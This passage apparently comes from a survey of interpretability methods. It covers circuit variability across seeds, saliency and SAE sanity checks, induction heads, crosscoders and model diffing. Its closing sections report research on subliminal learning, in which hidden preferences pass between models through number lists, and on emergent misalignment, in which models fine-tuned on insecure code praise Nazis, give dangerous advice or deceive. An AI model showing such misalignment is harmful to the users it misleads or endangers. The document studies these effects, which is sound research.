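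Circuit size changes abruptly because it counts whole heads. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one network and 94.9% in another, the circuit sizes at a threshold of 0.95 are two and three. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in success rate thus becomes a 50% difference in circuit size. A threshold can also hide differences. At 0.90, the circuits for seeds 81 and 343 are the same size, although the success rates of their best pairs differ by 7 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 would increase the circuit size for seeds 49 and 343 from two heads to three.

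The evidence that OpenAI's network differs from the others is much stronger, because that network's best pair succeeds less than half the time. But OpenAI trained it separately, with its own recipe, so the seed may not be the cause of the difference. Researchers who report a circuit size should also report the success rates it is based on, because these show how close each network is to the threshold.

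### False claims on small samples

He and colleagues could calculate these success rates exactly for their 2,048 pairs of prompts. Researchers usually test a circuit on a smaller sample and treat the measured success rate as the true one. To find out how often this goes wrong, He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set, so the claim that some set of this size clears the threshold was false. The usual method accepted this claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

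Sampling error explains most of this. If a set of heads succeeds 95% of the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.5 points with 2,000, so a shortfall of half a point is hard to detect. Testing many sets and keeping the best can make the problem worse, since some sets will do well by luck.

An error of half a point is often harmless. It is more serious when it changes the circuit size, since two seeds might then appear to have different circuits purely because of the prompts.

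He and colleagues propose a test that continues until the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. It accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 trials on the language models. The number of interventions it needs roughly quadruples each time the distance to the threshold halves. To confirm that two heads are enough at 0.9, it typically needed 391 interventions for seed 81, which clears the threshold by 7.5 points, and 72,728 for seed 343, which clears it by about half a point.

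This test controls the error from using a limited number of prompts on one network. It doesn't predict the result for a network trained from another seed or help a researcher choose the threshold.

### Same accuracy, different rules

A difference between circuits may not matter if the networks always behave alike. But networks that agree on familiar inputs can follow different rules elsewhere. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tested this with 270 small transformers that learned to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

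- Equal count: the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no parenthesis closes before a matching one has opened.

Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())", or met neither condition, like "())))". The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested.

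All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 mostly classified strings by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a rule that none of them used on familiar strings. Which rule a network learned depended partly on the number of layers and other settings and partly on chance. With identical settings, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could move accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

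The researchers then asked whether they could predict a network's rule from how it processed familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that track violations, which are positions where more parentheses have closed than opened. In "())(", for example, the third position is a violation. A head counted as tracking violations if, at the end of the string, its attention to them was consistently higher or consistently lower than its attention to other positions.

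Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head, so some must implement the rule in another way. The link held separately for two-layer and three-layer networks. Knowing whether a network had such a head also improved predictions of whether it followed the rule, compared with using the training settings alone.

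A similar pattern appeared in 79 networks that learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, since both are "does". The two rules give different results only when a clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main auxiliary. Of the networks with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar ones, which is the grammatical rule. Of the networks that followed this rule, 85% had such a head.

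These heads do not necessarily cause the behaviour they predict. When the researchers forced all heads in the parenthesis networks to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of violation-tracking head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But networks with the other type followed it more often, so that type seems to make networks less likely to follow the rule. The researchers suggest it may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Spreading attention evenly had almost no effect on the question-forming networks.

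The link is a correlation across many networks, so studying a single one could not have revealed it. Intervening on one network would have made some of the best predictors look harmful or irrelevant. Interventions on familiar inputs can also mislead, because a part of the network that appears unimportant on those inputs may be very important on unfamiliar ones. Spreading attention evenly lowered the parenthesis networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings.

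### Fine-tuning runs that end up in different places

Networks that share most of their training can also learn different rules when their seeds differ. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of BERT, an older language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same base model and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning data and the initial weights of a new final layer.

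A network can do fairly well on this task by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". Juneja and colleagues therefore tested each network on pairs of sentences that contain the same words but do not follow from each other.

They also blended the weights of every pair of networks and looked for barriers, as Frankle and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They used the largest rise in error along any part of the line between two networks. The networks formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and high ones between them:

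| | Larger cluster (88 networks) | Smaller cluster (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on misleading pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

On ordinary pairs, the clusters differed by only half a percentage point. On misleading pairs, the smaller cluster almost always relied on shared words. The larger cluster did better but was still wrong most of the time, and its networks varied considerably. Other tests suggested that the networks in the larger cluster relied more on grammatical structure, although they used shortcuts of their own.

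Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons within each head to check whether the barriers only reflected a different order of neurons. With their method, they found no better match than the existing order. The two clusters therefore probably contain different solutions, though the researchers did not look for the circuits behind them.

It is less clear how general the result is. Juneja and colleagues found two clusters again when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but the clusters differed much less in accuracy on misleading examples. On a test of grammar, only one of 48 networks was separate from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was initially trained for longer, did much better on the misleading pairs and formed no clear clusters. The clusters also largely disappeared when the researchers trained BERT's new final layer alone before training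 the rest.

Juneja and colleagues also followed the paraphrase networks during fine-tuning. Some networks near the boundary between the clusters moved into the larger cluster, but those well inside the smaller one moved further from the boundary as training continued. More training would probably not have corrected these networks, but a researcher could perhaps have predicted which shortcut they would use by comparing them with other runs early on.

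## What do checkpoints saved during training show?

Checkpoints let a researcher compare a finished network with earlier versions of itself to find out when a feature or circuit forms, and whether it forms before or after the behaviour it might explain. The simplest comparison is between the finished network and the same network before training, when its weights are still random. If an interpretability method gives equally convincing results on both, those results are not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

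### Saliency maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most for a network's answer. The basic method works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how much a category's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, also sets negative values to zero along the way.

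Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. After each replacement, they compared the new saliency map with the original. The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random.

They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures, because the shuffled labels had no real relationship to the pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

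Some other methods multiply the gradient by the value of the pixel, and their maps can be misleading. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values of 0, 1 and 0, and the gradients are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8. The map is then (0, −0.5, 0). With random weights, the gradients might be −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives (0, 0.6, 0). Both maps highlight the middle pixel because it is the only one that isn't black, even though the sign of its value in the map has changed. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real maps. After they randomised several blocks of the network, an outline of the bird in one photograph was still visible, but the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, was about zero.

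"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the methods that failed its test to an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained network, yet its output looks much like a saliency map, and a person can easily mistake the edges of a bird for the reason a network answered "bird". A method whose maps don't depend on the weights can't help anyone find a fault in a particular network. But passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because different weights would give different noise.

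The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. This time guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed. When an image contains only one object, an edge map and a correct saliency map may highlight the same pixels, so the test can't easily distinguish them. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first appeared.

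### Interpretable latents from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the checkpoint from before the first training step. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

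Each SAE's score was based on explanations that a language model wrote for 100 of its latents. A language model then read each explanation along with passages in which some tokens were marked, and judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active. For many of the models, the explanations for randomised networks scored about as well as those for the trained network. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for the smallest Pythia models and narrower for larger ones.

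The scores are not meaningless, because they fell to about chance in a further control. In that control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that even the same word looked different every time. In an ordinary random network, each token still starts with a fixed vector, and the network passes on much of that information. Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Suppose the input is

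x = Dz

where z is a list of properties, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. If a layer multiplies the input by random weights W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z

z contains the same properties as before in different directions, so an SAE may still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks can make their activations sparser, but they do not determine which effect matters more.

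The latents did differ in another respect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, so most of their latents responded to one or a few particular tokens. High entropy does not prove that a latent is abstract, though, because it was also high in the control with random token vectors.

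Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found learned features, though they do not claim that SAEs fail to find them. A latent for the word "serendipitous" may have an excellent explanation in both a trained network and a random one, but a latent for sarcasm would be much harder to account for in a random network. A researcher can therefore run the same analysis on the untrained network and focus on what appears only in the trained one.

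Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another let them move only slightly from their random starting positions, and a third fixed the encoder directions. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of how precisely researchers could use them to edit a model's knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Even causal tests may therefore fail to show that an SAE has found the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs stay close to where they start, which may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found such different latents with different tool seeds.

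### Induction heads and in-context learning

With more checkpoints, a researcher can tell when during training a change happened. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which help a network repeat earlier text. If a text contains "Mr Dursley", for instance, an induction head makes the network more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads account for in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability with the score

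L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the model's average errors (negative log probabilities) on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They identified induction heads separately, by giving the models random sequences of tokens twice in a row and checking which heads attended to the token that had come next the first time.

Across 34 models, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The in-context learning score jumped at the same time, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Models with only one layer never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved.

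The change also affected individual predictions as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred. It became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads and better in-context learning could appear at the same time without one causing the other. The models might have learned at that point to combine information from different layers, which could have made both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning possible. The largest models had only 15 checkpoints each, so the coincidence was also less surprising for them.

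They therefore changed when induction heads could form. To decide where to attend, a head compares the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. An induction head needs the key to include information about the token before it, and in an ordinary model a head in an earlier layer has to supply this. That is why induction heads need at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues altered the calculation so that each key was a mixture,

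k′_j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_{j−1}

where k_j is the original key for token j and a is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A single layer is then enough. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is hard to explain as a coincidence, and it also counts against the idea that the models first had to learn to combine layers.

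In small models made up only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from the trained network and found that almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They could not do this for their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

### When the explanation stops being true

Later work suggests that induction heads become less important for some kinds of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 language models and tested how well the models did a new task after seeing a few examples. Performance, especially in the larger models, depended mainly on another type of head, the function vector head, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate.

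Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training. They speculate that the copying done by induction heads helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could be important for learning an ability that later depends on a different mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues also averaged over all kinds of text, where names and phrases often repeat and simple copying helps, while Yin and Steinhardt tested specific tasks. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the score could stay constant while the mechanism changed, and that their case was stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training.

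Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that researchers should study how networks change during training, not only the finished network. They write that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2023), who found that in-context learning itself can be limited to an early stage of training. A researcher who identifies when a circuit appears therefore has to check later checkpoints to see whether the network still uses it.

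### Changing when a structure forms

Olsson and colleagues' experiment with altered keys illustrates a general way to test causes during training. If a structure usually forms shortly before an ability appears, a researcher can make the structure form earlier or later and check whether the ability also appears earlier or later.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues studied syntactic attention structure, a pattern in which attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. They had noticed that this structure appears suddenly during a language model's training and that the model's grammatical ability improves afterwards. Biderman and colleagues report that Chen's group changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it causes the later improvement.

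Suppose a structure normally appears at step 20,000 and an ability at step 30,000. If a researcher delays the structure until step 40,000 and the ability then appears at step 50,000, the structure probably contributes to the ability. If the ability still appears at step 30,000, the network doesn't need the structure to acquire it. Whatever delays the structure may also slow other parts of training, which could itself delay the ability, so the researcher needs to check that unrelated abilities appear at their usual times.

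To establish both how an ability arose and how it works now, a researcher has to change when a part of the network forms during training and also disable that part in the finished network. A network may need a part to learn an ability but not to use it afterwards, as may be true of some induction heads. It may also come to depend on a part that formed long after the ability first appeared.

### Neurons left over from early training

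Class-selective neurons show how misleading it can be to study only the finished network. These neurons respond mainly to one of an image classifier's categories, such as ambulances. They are easy to label, and researchers once saw them as a promising way to understand networks.

According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found that selective neurons harm a network's performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later explained this by showing that these neurons are a remnant of early training. The neurons' labels accurately describe their activations, since the neurons do respond to the labeled categories, but it is a mistake to assume that the network works well because of them.

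Retraining with different seeds might not have exposed this mistake. If every training run goes through the same early stage, every finished network could contain similar remnants, and a researcher might take this as a sign that they matter. She could disable the neurons to discover that they are unhelpful, but she would need earlier checkpoints to learn where they came from. The finding concerns neurons that are selective for output categories, so it does not show that every easily labelled neuron is a leftover. For instance, a car detector that supplies information to later layers may be useful for recognising many kinds of scene.

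### The same algorithm with different parts

A circuit can also keep working while its parts change. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training in Pythia models of several sizes. According to Biderman and colleagues, the high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, but the particular components involved changed considerably.

A head number refers to the same head at every checkpoint in a training run, but not across seeds. So if head 8.6 stops contributing and another head takes over during a run, training has reorganised the network.

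A description such as "this network copies the name that appears only once" may therefore apply to many checkpoints, while a list of the heads responsible applies to only one. Biderman and colleagues conclude that claims about individual neurons often describe a network at the wrong level for a scientific theory. Someone who wants to edit or monitor a network still needs the list of heads, and has to update it if training continues.

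### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can follow features that are spread over many neurons by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. If a researcher instead trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint and matched the latents, she couldn't tell whether a missing latent reflected a change in the network or just the SAE's seed.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, adapted the method, which Lindsey and colleagues had introduced the year before, to checkpoints. They gave the same text to each checkpoint c and recorded its activations x_c. The crosscoder combines these into one list of latent activations,

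f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

and then uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations:

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

Training minimises

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i^c‖

The first term is the total reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using latents, where f_i is the activation of latent i and W_dec,i^c is the direction it adds at checkpoint c. Latent 5, for example, has one activation for each token but a different direction at every checkpoint. The researcher doesn't have to match it across checkpoints, because it has the same number in all of them.

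The penalty also makes it possible to see when a feature appears. If latent 5 doesn't help to reconstruct the first checkpoint, a long direction there only adds to the penalty, so training shortens it towards zero. For two checkpoints, researchers compare the lengths using the relative decoder norm,

‖W_dec,i^2‖ / (‖W_dec,i^1‖ + ‖W_dec,i^2‖)

If the lengths are 0 and 2, the result is 1, which means only the later checkpoint uses the latent. Equal lengths give 0.5, which means both checkpoints use it.

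A latent with the same number at every checkpoint may not have the same meaning at each one. The crosscoder calculates each latent's activation from all the checkpoints together, so a latent may be active because the last checkpoint represents plural nouns, even though the latent's direction at the first checkpoint represents just words that end in "s". The crosscoder also has its own tool seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds and got consistently good reconstructions, but, as with SAEs, this does not show that the same latents recur across seeds.

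### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy on a test of this was about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of training and more than 90% after 4 billion. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of three checkpoints, saved after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

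A latent's length doesn't show whether the network uses it for a particular task. They therefore estimated what would happen to the model's preference for the correct verb if they set the latent to zero, and called this the indirect effect. To compare two checkpoints, they used

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

where IE₁ and IE₂ are the indirect effects at the earlier and later checkpoints. If removing a latent changes the preference by 0.1 at the first and 0.3 at the second, RelIE is 0.75. With three checkpoints, they calculated each one's share of the total.

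At 1 billion tokens, important latents responded to specific pieces of words, such as the "ans" in "vans". One that mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By 286 billion tokens, the important latents included one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens, so the network seems to have kept reorganising how it did the task after it had learned to do it well.

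After 6 billion tokens of training, BLOOM, a multilingual model, had a latent that responded to the main verb only in English. Later in training, more of the latents important for agreement in one language were also important in others, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the latents Hindi shared with other languages concerned punctuation or brackets.

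People labelled each latent after reading the passages that most activated it, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that this method is subjective. They also found latents from early checkpoints harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the apparent progress from simple patterns to grammar. The indirect effects are estimates based on gradients, so they don't strictly establish that a latent causes the behaviour.

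The penalty in the crosscoder's objective also pushes useful contributions towards zero, because it grows with the size of a latent's contribution. Ge and colleagues, who also used crosscoders to follow concepts through training, replaced it with a penalty that levels off, so a large contribution is penalised no more than a moderate one. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adopted this penalty to study a part of the network that most developmental research overlooks.

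### When a network knows more than its output shows

Researchers often date an ability by when a model begins to give correct answers. He, Shen and colleagues point out that an answer depends on two things that are both changing. The model's layers produce a final list of activations, called the hidden state, and the readout converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout has a row of weights w_v for each token v, and the token's score is

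ℓ_v = h · w_v

where h is the hidden state. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

so it can change even if the hidden state does not. Suppose the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" is (2, 1). If the readout's row for "are" is (0.1, 0.5) and its row for "is" is (0.4, 0.1), the scores are 0.7 and 0.9, and the model wrongly prefers "is". If the rows later become (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.5), the same hidden state gives scores of 1.5 and 0.9, and the model prefers "are". The authors show a real case of this with the same sentence and an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B.

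He, Shen and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as input, to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512 of 143,000, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. No readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better than chance on those hidden states either. A probe fitted only to the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the first probe wasn't relying on the words alone.

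He, Shen and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints. It works like Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder, but each input is a token's row of weights instead of the activations for a piece of text. In three sizes of Pythia, the readout changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Of the 21 crosscoders they trained on Pythia, 20 showed the most change in this period and the other showed it in an adjacent one. Over roughly the same period, the rows came to reflect categories of meaning, such as words for animals.

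This is close to when induction heads form in large models, about 1% to 2% of the way through training. The readout could therefore cause part of the sudden rise in in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured from the models' predictions. They measured where heads attend without using the readout, so the readout can't explain why induction heads appeared at the same time. The problem also affects some research on circuits. He, Shen and colleagues note that Tigges and colleagues measured some heads by their effect through the readout, so a head's score might change between checkpoints even if its output did not.

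A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the readout affects how soon a model's predictions catch up with what a probe can find, He, Shen and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Its weights changed 16 times as quickly in the fastest model as in the slowest. Predictions caught up sooner when the readout learned faster, and the final errors were nearly the same. The team trained each model only once. Changing the readout's speed also changed the hidden states, so the experiment does not completely isolate the readout's effect.

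### Changes that checkpoints miss

Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints in their main comparison for Pythia-1B, and nearly 99% of the training took place between the second and third. A feature that formed after 20 billion tokens and disappeared before 286 billion would be missing from all three. They chose checkpoints around visible changes in accuracy and activations, which makes good use of a few checkpoints but can miss changes that affect neither.

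Wide spacing also makes separate events look simultaneous. If a circuit forms at step 1,100 and an ability appears at step 1,900, a researcher with checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 first sees both at step 2,000. With 15 checkpoints there are 14 intervals, so two unrelated changes would fall in the same one about 7% of the time if every interval were equally likely, and more often if both tend to happen early. Even in He, Shen and colleagues' small models, the readout's features typically peaked at step 128, 64 or 32, which were neighbouring checkpoints, so the order is clear but the exact size of the shift is not.

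Averages can hide sudden changes even when the checkpoints are close together. If a model learns 100 skills abruptly, each at a different time, its average error may still fall smoothly. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that found such breakthroughs by looking at different types of example separately. Olsson and colleagues also looked at predictions separately in their analysis of "The Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter", where one prediction improved while the other got worse.

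A single training run also doesn't show whether the events had to happen in that order. Even if the order recurs in repeated runs such as PolyPythias, the first structure may only be quicker to learn, like the wheel detector in the earlier example. To find out, researchers still have to train the network without that structure.

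## What does comparing a model with its fine-tuned version show?

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which internal features the extra training strengthened or weakened. Interventions can then show which of these changes affect the model's behaviour. Researchers call this approach model diffing, after the programs that list the differences between two versions of a file. Most of its successes so far involve small, artificial changes, and it is less clear how well the methods work on the training used for commercial models.

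Because each neuron keeps its position during fine-tuning, researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Suppose three neurons have activations of (2, 0, 1) in the base model and (2, 0.5, 1) in the fine-tuned model. The difference is (0, 0.5, 0), so only the second neuron responds differently. In a network trained from another seed, the same three neurons might be in a different order, with activations of (0.5, 1, 2). Subtraction would then give (−1.5, 1, 1), which is meaningless because it compares mismatched neurons.

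This comparison works only if neurons and directions mostly keep their roles during fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits and leaves the weights close to their original values. There are exceptions, such as the dog detector that became a waterfall detector.

### Subliminal learning

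Experiments in which a student model picks up a teacher model's favourite animal by learning from the teacher's lists of numbers give indirect evidence that related models use the same directions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that researchers discard any teacher answer that contains anything except numbers, so the student never sees the animal's name.

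Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required teacher and student to share a base model. They also gave a theoretical reason, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and learning the preference moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. This changes the teacher's output on any text by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small step to match the new output, its weights move by

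Δθ = η Jᵀ(Jδ)

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then

δ · Δθ = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move at all.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input (1, 1) represents the number task, and (1, 0) represents the question about animals. Learning the preference raises the teacher's w₁ by 2, so both of its outputs rise by 2. Training a student only on the number task raises each of its weights by 1. Its output then rises by 2 on the number task, matching the teacher's change, and by 1 on the animal question. In an unrelated student, the animal question might correspond to (1, −1), and the same update would leave the answer unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*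 (2026) likewise argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that link the preference to the numbers.

Some later results match those of Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, dogs or tigers. The student named the animal no more often than before (for cats, 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after). Training OLMo on Qwen's numbers also had little effect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions, and a student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student.

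Others have found weak transfer between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named it in 57% to 80% of its answers.

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common and found some transfer in every condition. Among the affected Pythia students, the probability of the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of one model. It rose by 6 points when they shared only their initial weights, and by 0.8 points when they shared neither initial weights nor data order.

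Sharing a base model with the teacher gave students no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it generated. One likely reason is that these include probabilities for animal names, so the preference is no longer hidden in unrelated data. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left the animals' names out of the training objective.

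Tang and colleagues also found that some models in PolyPythias, a public set of controls, did not use different seeds for their initial weights, although those weights were supposed to be the only difference between them. The team had to train two new models to make the comparison.

### Emergent misalignment as a controlled experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) included controls for the effect of further training when they discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about the flaws. The model then also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

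Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets, which Betley and colleagues used to fine-tune further copies of the same model:

| Fine-tuning data | What the user asks for | What the model learns to answer | Malicious answers to unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | Almost none |
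| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Almost none |

The secure dataset shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The educational dataset shows that learning to write insecure code is not enough either. It has the same answers as the insecure dataset and differs only in that the user asks for the flaws and gives a good reason.

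Other researchers have repeated the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on the insecure code raised its misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on one benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took two GPT and two Qwen models and compared the base version of each with an insecure variant and a matched secure variant. The insecure data made all four models less aligned. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that found no such effect in a smaller Qwen model.

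The educational data was a less perfect control than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each control dataset with seven seeds. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they added a note saying the answer was for a class, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure models still gave almost none. GPT-4o models showed little of this effect (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, then, the legitimate reason confined misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data but did not entirely prevent it.

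In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest why the reason matters. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. When tested without the instruction, models trained on this data were much less misaligned than models trained on the code alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad code less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. An instruction that described the insecure code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention any flaws had no such benefit. Without this last instruction as a placebo, they could not have shown that the meaning of the added text matters.

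Fine-tuning also has its own random seed. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction meant to keep the model from adopting his identity. Under one later prompt, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, so comparing the original model with only one copy could have either missed this behavior or found it often.

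### Subtracting activations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal cause. They first extended the experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the models that learned incorrect advice became broadly misaligned. The team, based at OpenAI, then compared the models as follows:

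1. Train an SAE with about 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data.
2. Give the original model and a fine-tuned one the same 44 prompts, and calculate how much the average activation of each latent changed.
3. Take the 1,000 latents whose activations increased most. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see if it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the fine-tuned model's to see if it reduces misalignment.
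4. Read the texts that most activate the latents with the strongest effects.

Because both models use the same SAE, the researchers don't have to match latents, and the tool seed can't by itself make one model look different from the other.

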